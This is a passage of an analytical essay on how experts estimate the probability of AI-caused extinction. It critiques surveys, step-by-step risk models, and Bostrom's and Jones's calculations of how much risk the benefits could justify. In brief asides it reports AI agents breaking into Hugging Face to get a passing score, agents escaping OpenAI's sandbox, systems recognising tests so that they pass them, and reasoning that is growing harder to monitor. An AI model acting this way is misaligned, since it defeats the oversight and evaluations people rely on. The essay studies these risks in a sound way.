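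The individuals in the table are also not a random sample of experts. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to announce a figure. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". He is one of twelve current and former laboratory staff interviewed for a series by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that approached people through its own contacts. Palisade admits that its sample includes too many members of safety teams, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

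### Near-certainty and dismissal

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI argue that nothing will stop AI abilities at the human level. They also claim that the goals developers specify in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot read a system's plans because they grow neural networks instead of designing them. In their view, almost any goal is easier to reach with resources that people also need, so a system could destroy humanity without wanting to harm it.

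The argument's strongest claim is that developers would not know the system's goal. A clean training record is compatible with several goals, as the bookkeeping example showed. But near-certainty also requires that almost all the goals training might plausibly produce would be lethal, and that nobody would notice in time. Training on human writing might make tolerable goals much more likely than drawing goals at random would. Soares himself uses milder words in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, calling everyone's death "the most likely outcome".

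Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and that the greater danger is a few companies controlling what people read and hear. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, that humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for status and mates, and that a machine would have it only if somebody put it there. LeCun also believes that large language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence.

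LeCun is right that intelligence does not make a system seek power, but a system can do great damage while pursuing a mundane goal if people are in the way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently only pursuing a passing score. LeCun's doubts about language models are more reassuring, but only until someone finds a better method, which he is also trying to do.

An essay in the magazine Persuasion makes a similar argument. Its author argues that intelligence is a range of competencies that nobody can place on a single scale, and that self-improvement always levels off. Both points may be true and people could still be in danger. A system could outperform the best humans at almost every cognitive task even if nobody can combine those tasks into one score, and its progress might level off far above the human level. The author is also reassured that users can read a chatbot's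 deliberations, but OpenAI's own tests of Astra suggest that this safeguard is weakening.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also trained in microbiology, argues in the Scripps News report that an attempt to make a lethal virus would more likely fail than succeed, because it needs the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI system could trick a human into doing the laboratory work. But that human would still face the obstacles Xing describes. Xing's objection is a good reason to doubt the shortest forecasts, since experiments take time however clever their designer is. It is less reassuring over several decades, or about systems far more capable than today's best biologists.

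### How people arrive at a number

Some researchers break the question into steps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four layers of protection, any one of which would save humanity:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity.
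- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Catastrophe requires all four layers to fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through the fourth. The authors try several sets of inputs.

| Chance that the layer holds, if earlier ones have failed | Pessimist | "Alignment fan" | Moderate optimist | Strong optimist |
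|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Alignment | 10% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Oversight | 10% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 66% | 22% | 6% | 0.01% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each layer as the pessimist and ends up with a risk 6,561 times lower, because multiplying the four guesses also multiplies the disagreements about each one. The paper rejects the strong optimist's inputs because each layer faces serious obstacles, and concludes that the risk is at least 5%. That figure covers a few thousand years and includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, so it is not comparable with a forecast for the next decade.

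The exercise is most useful for showing what else someone must believe to hold a low estimate. Someone who is 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will hold can keep the total risk below 5% only if they are also more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if extremely powerful systems arrived. A critic who only calls the disaster scenario speculative has given no reason for that second figure.

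How an argument is divided into steps can also change the estimate. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists six things that must all happen for catastrophe to follow. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 12%. Someone who splits the same story into eight steps and gives each 70% gets less than 6%. The steps in the longer list should get higher probabilities, because each covers less, but people tend to give middling probabilities whatever the step. The same bias can raise the risk estimate if an author instead lists six things that must all go right, since giving each 70% leaves only a 12% chance of survival.

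Another method is to find a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and count how often they ended badly, as insurers do for house fires. Mandel points out that human extinction by AI has no closely matching class, so people fall back on loose analogies. The data don't show which analogy is right. Comparing superintelligence to earlier technologies is encouraging because none has wiped out humanity, but nobody would be left to record a case where one had. The record of other species is far worse. Mandel cites an estimate that over 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, although most took far longer than a decade to disappear.

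Surveys avoid that choice by asking many people and reporting the median answer. The AI Impacts survey is the most careful of its kind. Its organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10% of those invited, and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio pools three versions of the question and reports that 51% of respondents put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high figures.

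People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked for this bias in the previous round, but no check can recover the opinions of people who did not reply. The survey may also be biased in the other direction. The organisers think that staff at the leading companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

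Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked attendees of a Harvard event on the subject an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. Changes to the question and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

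The wording of a question also affects the answers, though it affects estimates of catastrophe less than predicted dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the organisers asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile, and they suggest that many respondents had no settled view. Estimates of catastrophe varied less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that three of the four versions of the question in 2023 produced a median of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. Wording therefore seems to have little effect on these estimates, but their consistency doesn't show that they are well founded, because a person who guesses a small round number will probably guess a similar one when the question changes slightly.

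Few researchers seem to think about extinction unprompted. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* likewise describes more immediate and more varied worries. This is consistent with the 10% median, since someone can think a disaster fairly unlikely and still consider the risk far too high. But it casts doubt on whether most respondents had studied the question before answering.

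Language models' estimates of the risk do not help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the estimates of 241 models with those of the researchers in the 2023 survey. The models' answers cluster around 10%, while the middle 90% of the researchers' answers range from 0% to 70%. The models probably learnt the figure from published polls, so their agreement adds no evidence.

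### What the numbers are worth

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against using estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that a forecast deserves trust if it rests on past cases, a tested theory, or the judgement of someone with a proven record. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no tested theory of it. Forecasters have built their records on events that happen fairly often, such as elections and wars, and nobody has shown that this skill carries over to extinction by AI. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, forecasters have no special knowledge of this risk, and stating their guesses as percentages makes them look like measurements.

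Some arithmetic supports their point about records. Forecasters often receive a Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If two people forecast an event that never happens, one at 1% and the other at 0.01%, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. The first person thought the event a hundred times more likely, yet the scores barely differ, and ordinary errors on everyday questions would outweigh the difference.

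Waiting would not settle the tournament's dispute either, since extinction would leave no one to compare the forecasts and survival would be only weak evidence. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100, and the AI experts gave it 97%. By Bayes' rule, survival would therefore shift the odds between the two forecasts by a factor of only 1.03 in the superforecasters' favor.

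Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In spring 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked both groups how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Both expected between three and four hours, up from an hour and a half when the survey began. The superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. If the superforecasters of 2022 had similar views, expecting slow progress cannot be the only reason they gave extinction a low probability. But a good record of forecasting task lengths would still be little evidence that someone can predict what happens after AI passes the human level.

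Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the Scripps News report that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong. Predictions that a superintelligence will cause extinction, or that it will be safe, mostly fail this test until it is too late. Parts of the argument can be tested now, such as whether AI systems cheat, recognise when they are being tested or get past barriers. The evidence on these points has made the danger more credible, but it does not establish a probability of extinction.

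Some forecasts have recently become much more pessimistic. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* described growing alarm in the AI safety community, a small field dominated by nonprofits that mainly fear existential risks. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very many people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. The most influential new evidence came from METR, whose researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion. Even if METR is right, faster progress would not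 necessarily make the outcome worse, though it would leave less time to solve the problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about precision. Nobody has shown that the risk is 10% and not 2% or 30%. But unpredictability is no evidence of safety, as Scott Alexander argued against Cowen, so some people are wrong to infer from it that the risk is small or that developers may ignore it until somebody proves otherwise. A developer who goes ahead is in effect betting that the risk is low enough, and has no better data than the people who say it is high.

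Not knowing how likely catastrophe is doesn't make it likely either. Anyone can invent a disaster that nobody can rule out, and most of these deserve no attention. The danger from superintelligence deserves more, because companies are trying to build it and researchers have already seen the relevant kinds of misbehaviour in weaker systems. Irving says his 50% estimate reflects how many basic questions remain open, and he doesn't expect it to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before humanity either makes it through or doesn't. An estimate like that summarises what he knows, so a policy that makes sense only at exactly 50% would be a poor one.

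### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a developer does produce an argument that the risk is tiny. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), explain why nobody should simply adopt its figure. They had particle colliders among their examples, but the reasoning is general. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

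The argument gives only P(X | A), the risk if its reasoning is correct. The true risk also depends on how likely the argument is to contain a mistake, P(not A), and on how dangerous the activity would be if it did, P(X | not A). P(X | not A) is the risk a careful person would assign if they had never seen the argument. It is not 1, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

An argument might give a risk of one in a billion but have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000.

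| | Chance of this case | Risk in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 0.999 | 0.000000001 | 0.000000000999 |
| The argument is flawed | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.000001000999 |

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the argument's figure, and the possible flaw accounts for 99.9% of it. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total. The only ways to lower it are to make a flaw less likely or to find separate reasons to think the activity is safe.

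An estimate of the risk can be wrong for several reasons. The theory behind it may be wrong, for example about how training shapes a system's goals. The theory may be right but the model of the situation may leave something out, such as the possibility that hundreds of agents will cooperate. Or the calculation may contain a mistake.

For superintelligence, the chance that the safety case is flawed and the risk if it is flawed are both probably larger than in the example. Suppose a safety case again puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious flaw, and the risk if it is flawed is 1%. The total risk is then about 1 in 2,000. To reduce it to one in a million without lowering that 1%, the developer would need a safety case with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw.

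A second argument could help a great deal if it were independent of the first. Suppose each argument, if sound, would establish a risk of one in a billion, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Both would then be flawed in only one case in a million. If the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But two arguments by the same team, about the same system and based on the same tests, are likely to share mistakes.

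The formula also limits confidence in disaster. If Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning gives a 99% chance that everyone dies, and someone would otherwise put the risk at 10%, that person must be more than 95% sure the reasoning is sound to put the overall risk at 95%. Few arguments about technology that does not yet exist deserve so much trust. A reader who gives this one a 50% chance of being sound would still put the risk at about 55%.

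P(not A) and P(X | not A) are themselves guesses, so the formula cannot produce a reliable estimate. It can still help show that an estimate is unreasonable, because a very low figure requires great confidence in an argument, and people can compare that confidence with how often similar arguments have failed. For AI, the record is short and not encouraging. OpenAI had tested the sandbox meant to isolate its agents, but the agents later got out. One failure does not establish a rate, but it makes an error rate of one in 10,000 very hard to claim for arguments about systems far more capable than those agents.

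## Can the benefits to people alive today justify a high risk?

Someone who accepts that the risk is high, or that nobody knows how high it is, may still think the benefits to people justify taking it. Bostrom made the most detailed argument of this kind in February 2026. He adopts the person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who would exist anyway and ignores people it might bring into existence. Most people alive today would otherwise die within a few decades, and Bostrom asks when it would be in their interest to launch a superintelligence that might save them or kill them all at once.

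Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. Without surgery, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient, but success would bring many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette because people will still die if they decline to build superintelligence, whereas someone who declines to play roulette is safe. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how long the patient would live afterwards and whether a better surgeon might soon become available.

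### Years of life gained and lost

The simplest version of the model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who faced that rate for ever would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

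(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

The general form allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Write m0 for the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m1 for the rate after a successful launch, so that the average remaining lifespans are 1/m0 and 1/m1. Write q0 and q1 for the value of a year of life before and after. Launching then gives people more quality-adjusted life if

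x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0).

If later life were twice as good as present life, the cut-off would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of life affects the cut-off far more. If superintelligence never cured ageing and added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the cut-off would be 33%, or 67% if all 60 years were also twice as good.

Even 33% is far above what any safety engineer would allow. The arithmetic is correct, and the result holds even without optimism about alignment. It follows from counting a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one and giving no weight to anything that happens after everyone now alive has died.

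### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but people continue to die during the wait. A reduction of 10% a year would lower a 50% risk to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

His formula has a feature that is easy to miss in his tables. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to a certain level, and that level does not depend on where the risk started. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, the level is

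(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

The starting risk determines only how long it takes to get there. The second column below uses this formula, and the waits come from Bostrom's tables.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
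| 10% | 19% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and progress is moderate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. But a wait of several years can be less cautious than it sounds. With progress of 10% a year, the best policy in this model is to launch while there is still a 19% chance that everyone dies.

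Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. By the same formulas, the best course is to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%, which gives people now alive an average of 774 more years. Waiting 40 years instead would lower the risk to about 6% and the average to 507 years. Someone who cared even moderately about humanity's survival for its own sake, which the model does not count, might well give up a third of those extra years to make extinction five times less likely.

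A cruder calculation doesn't use the 1,400-year figure. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of humanity. If a successful launch would end all those deaths, and if only the number of deaths matters, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should wait if they expect a year of safety work to remove a tenth of it (1 percentage point), but not if they expect it to remove only a twentieth (0.5 points). The decision therefore depends on how fast the risk is falling, which the published forecasts of catastrophe do not estimate.

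The check also shows that Bostrom's model is biased against short delays. To get an average of 40 more years of life from a constant death rate, he has to set that rate at 2.5% a year, about three times the real one. Real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies, while relatively more would die during a delay of many decades. If safety progress is 10% a year, replacing his death rate with the real one lowers the risk above which at least a short wait is worthwhile from 19% to about 6%.

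### Discounting and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, and allowing for the chance of dying, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and an expected 40 years are worth about 18, so the difference between them shrinks from 1,360 years to about 15.

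He then adds two refinements. Life after a successful launch might be twice as good. People may also be risk-averse about their own lives, in the sense that ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would live for 1,390. He measures this with a coefficient of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, where 0 would mean no risk aversion at all. His formulas imply these cut-offs for a choice between launching now and never launching:

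| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 44% |
| Later life twice as good | 72% |
| Risk aversion of 0.26 | 61% |

The figure of 97% is the least robust number in the paper, because an ordinary discount rate more than halves it. The best waiting time also depends on such assumptions. For a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's table changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years once he adds discounting. It changes back to launching immediately when he assumes that later life is twice as good, and then to waiting 4.4 years with risk aversion. When safety progress is fast, these assumptions hardly matter. At 50% a year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under all of them.

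Readers can test the coefficient of 0.26 against their own preferences. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, and a person with this coefficient would refuse it too. But the same person would accept the flip if winning made the rest of their life about 2.6 times as valuable. If we ignore discounting, someone with 40 good years left would accept an even chance of dying today for an even chance of having a little over 100 good years left. Many people would surely refuse that too, and for them the model understates the case for waiting. Economists estimated such coefficients from choices about ordinary lifespans and states of health, and nobody knows whether they apply to lives of many centuries.

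### Reaching the capability, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study, and he illustrates this with assumed rates. In his first scenario, the capability already exists, and safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year from then on. He keeps the discounting, the better quality of life and the risk aversion. The pauses below come from Bostrom's table, and the remaining risks follow from his assumed rates.

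| Risk when the capability arrives | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

All of these pauses end exactly when one of the assumed stages ends, at 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. So the table shows that people should pause for as long as safety work is going well, which is sensible, but it is not independent evidence that a pause of about a year is best. Nobody knows how long safety work would go well. If the real system turned out to be harder to understand than its weaker predecessors, there might be no early burst of progress at all. OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor is weak evidence that this could happen.

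Bostrom also considers what would happen if developers could reach the capability sooner, and sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the capability is ten years away, the risk is now 50%, and safety work cuts it by 5% a year until the capability arrives. If development runs its normal course, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years at the end and launch with a risk of about 16%. If developers can choose the pace, the best policy is to reach the capability at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of 26%. People would then get the benefits ten years earlier but accept ten more percentage points of extinction risk. The count of deaths suggests that accepting roughly one percentage point per year gained puts too much weight on speed.

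A fixed pause doesn't adjust to what researchers learn during it, so Bostrom adds safety tests. The decision-maker initially considers seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A single pass barely distinguishes a system with a 10% risk, which passes 90% of the time, from one with a 20% risk, which passes 80% of the time, but it helps rule out the worst systems. Passing the first test lowers the decision-maker's average risk estimate from 40% to about 24%.

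Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, but it does not always make the launch safer. In the first scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years after the capability arrives and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In the second, where later safety work goes faster, good test results lead to earlier launches, so the average launch comes about two years sooner and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%.

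These gains depend on dangerous systems being more likely to fail tests than safe ones. With evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize when they are being tested, dangerous systems could pass as often as safe ones, and a decision-maker who still trusted the results would launch too soon. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Wealth is a weaker reason than health

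Superintelligence might also make people very rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk extra wealth could justify. He finds that the answer depends mainly on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly additional money stops making people better off.

In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the gain in consumption outweighs the expected loss of life, which depends on how much a year of life is worth. Americans' willingness to pay for small reductions in their risk of death suggests about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. In the model, they should stop using the AI once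 a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because ten is the ratio of the 10% growth to the 1% risk.

How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. Economists measure curvature by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. At a coefficient of 3, the acceptable risk falls to 2%.

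Even with logarithmic utility, the answer depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is five. A year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption, so people should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

The role of curvature is easier to see in a one-off gamble, here with purely illustrative numbers. Suppose death has a utility of 0, present life has a utility of 6, and a successful launch makes everyone 50 times richer. With logarithmic utility, life afterwards is worth 6 + ln 50, or about 9.9, so the gamble is worth taking if the risk is below 1 − 6/9.9, or 39%. With a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it starts at 6 and can never exceed 7.

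| Coefficient | Utility when 50 times richer | Highest risk worth taking | The same for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 9.9 | 39% | Anything short of certain death |
| 1.5 | 7.7 | 22% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.98 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 8% | 8% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, going from 50 times richer to infinitely rich adds almost nothing to a person's well-being. The promise of unimaginable abundance from superintelligence therefore hardly strengthens the case for taking the risk, unless people's appetite for wealth is close to unlimited. Jones finds the logarithmic result unappealing for this reason and notes that much of economics works with coefficients above 1.

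Two other economists, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, are stricter still and find almost no tolerable risk at coefficients of 1.5 and 2, where the illustration above allows 22% and 14%. A gap this large can come from how a model scores extinction. Jones adds a constant to his utility function so that death is worth 0 and present life 6, in line with what people pay to avoid small risks. Without that constant, utility at a coefficient of 2 is −1/c. If a modeller then represented extinction as a fall in consumption to a thousandth of today's level, its utility would be −1,000, compared with −1 for present life, and the highest risk worth taking for a 50-fold rise in wealth would be 0.1%. The curvature would be the same, but extinction would be far worse relative to any possible gain. Jones's scale has the advantage of being based on evidence about how people value their lives, but that evidence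 comes from small risks to individuals, and people may think quite differently about a large risk to everyone.

In a second model, Jones compares taking a one-off risk on AI with continuing ordinary economic growth of 2% a year. This lowers the cut-offs, because people would become richer without AI too. At a coefficient of 2, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of only 4.9%, and an immediate leap to infinite consumption justifies 7.1%. If the AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cut-off for 10% growth rises to 29%. At a coefficient of 3, the longer life expectancy raises it from 1.9% to 26.5%.

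Longer life makes so much difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does as people get richer. An AI that reduces deaths from disease offers people more life, which is also what it puts at risk. The economic argument therefore supports Bostrom's choice to concentrate on lifespan, but it also means that his case depends on the medical prediction that AI will reduce these deaths.

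### Would very long lives follow?

No one has yet shown that ageing can be cured. A superintelligence would probably speed up biology a great deal, but experiments, trials and manufacturing take time. For this reason, Bostrom does not expect systems just short of superintelligence to reduce average death rates quickly. But a delay after launch would weaken his basic argument only slightly. If the therapies took ten years to arrive, the cut-off would fall from 97% to 96%.

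Superintelligence might also succeed without greatly extending lives. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful superintelligence would bring lives of 1,400 years, and otherwise it would add 20 years. Without discounting, the average is still 194 years and the cut-off is 79%, mostly because of the small chance of a very long life. With a discount rate of 3%, the same doubts bring the cut-off down to 19%. Doubting life extension is therefore not enough to dismiss the argument, but someone who doubts it and is also moderately impatient for benefits will reach a very different cut-off from Bostrom's headline figure.

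The model also defines risk narrowly, as the chance that AI kills people. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so an even higher chance of misalignment could be tolerable. That is true if death is the only thing to fear. But his calculation would count a world in which people lived for centuries with no say over their future as a success, although it would be an existential catastrophe. His quality weights are also always positive, so no outcome can be worse than death. Anyone who thinks a misaligned system might keep people alive in misery has to subtract that harm from the benefits he calculates.

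### Whether people want the trade, and who would lose

Haggstrom objects that the model replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation of their well-being. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks most would find it absurd to be asked. He considers it paternalistic to insist that their true interests favour an early launch, and he rejects such paternalism when it comes with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

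He gives no survey evidence for this prediction, but it is plausible. Besides more years of good life, people may want their children to grow up, or the world they know to continue. Bostrom argues that love between relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents might want a later launch for the sake of the young and grandchildren an earlier one for the sake of the old. That may be right for personal ties, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to survive, because there is no matching wish that favors an earlier launch.

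Bostrom cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He uses it against the idea that life has little value after about 70, and it is good evidence on that point. But the patients were also reluctant to give up time they were fairly sure of for better health, which does not suggest that they would be keen to risk it. The researchers did not ask about gambles or about lives of several centuries, so the study can't show whether the patients would risk their remaining time for a much longer life.

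Bostrom has replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, all things considered. He sees it as one element of a more plausible position and thinks it is worth studying separately. On the surgery comparison, he notes that a patient makes the final decision but may still want someone to analyse the options. He has also said that it would be misleading to read the 97% as an acceptable risk. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy if the risk is below that level, and it omits much that matters. This is a fair reading of the mathematics, and he writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But his table calls the risk "acceptable", so readers had good reason to take it that way. Haggstrom complains that the paper's disclaimer lets Bostrom deny responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take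 literally.

An average can also hide large differences between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay would benefit them if it cut the risk from AI by just over 0.07 percentage points. Someone with a serious illness might have a 20% chance of dying within the year. If the risk from AI is 10%, that person should prefer to launch at once even if waiting a year would remove the risk, because launching gives them a 90% chance of surviving, compared with 80% if they wait.

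Bostrom accepts this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones similarly expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. In the illustration with a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the American average could accept a 28% risk for a 50-fold rise in consumption, twice the figure for the average American.

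That argument works only if the poor and the sick receive the benefits. Extinction would kill everyone, but expensive therapies might reach only some people. If life expectancy rose to 1,400 years for one person in ten and stayed the same for the rest, the average would be 176 years. Under the simple model, a risk of up to 77% would then be acceptable, even though nine people in ten would bear it without gaining anything. Bostrom sets aside the question of which people and countries would gain most, so his claim that an early launch helps the worst off holds only if everyone shares in the benefits.

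Averages also don't distinguish between a chance that everyone dies and the certain death of some people. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second bargain monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom responds that deliberately killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that a lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The first reply is weaker for a developer, who would be carrying out the launch rather than just allowing it. Jones also treats the two kinds of risk as equal, but acknowledges that many people do not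 and that their view could justify more conservative cut-offs.

### Other ways to get the same benefits

The benefit of superintelligence is what it would add to the best alternative, just as the case for dangerous surgery depends on whether a drug might work instead. In his main tables, Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people would keep dying at today's rates. He agrees that a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence would change the answer. If people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most of them would live to see it.

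He tests an extreme case in which the death rate drops to one in 1,400 a year as soon as the capability for superintelligence arrives, before anyone launches it. With a starting risk of 50% in his first pause scenario, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate of 1.5%. The increase is smaller than one might expect because people in the model are still impatient for a better quality of life, and because safety progress is slow after the first year or so.

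Even a more modest medical advance would lower the acceptable risk for anyone who discounts the future. If ordinary medical research raised average remaining life from 40 to 100 years, superintelligence would still justify a risk of up to 93% without discounting. With a discount rate of 3% and no difference in quality of life, the highest justifiable risk would be 23%, about half of what it is with today's medicine.

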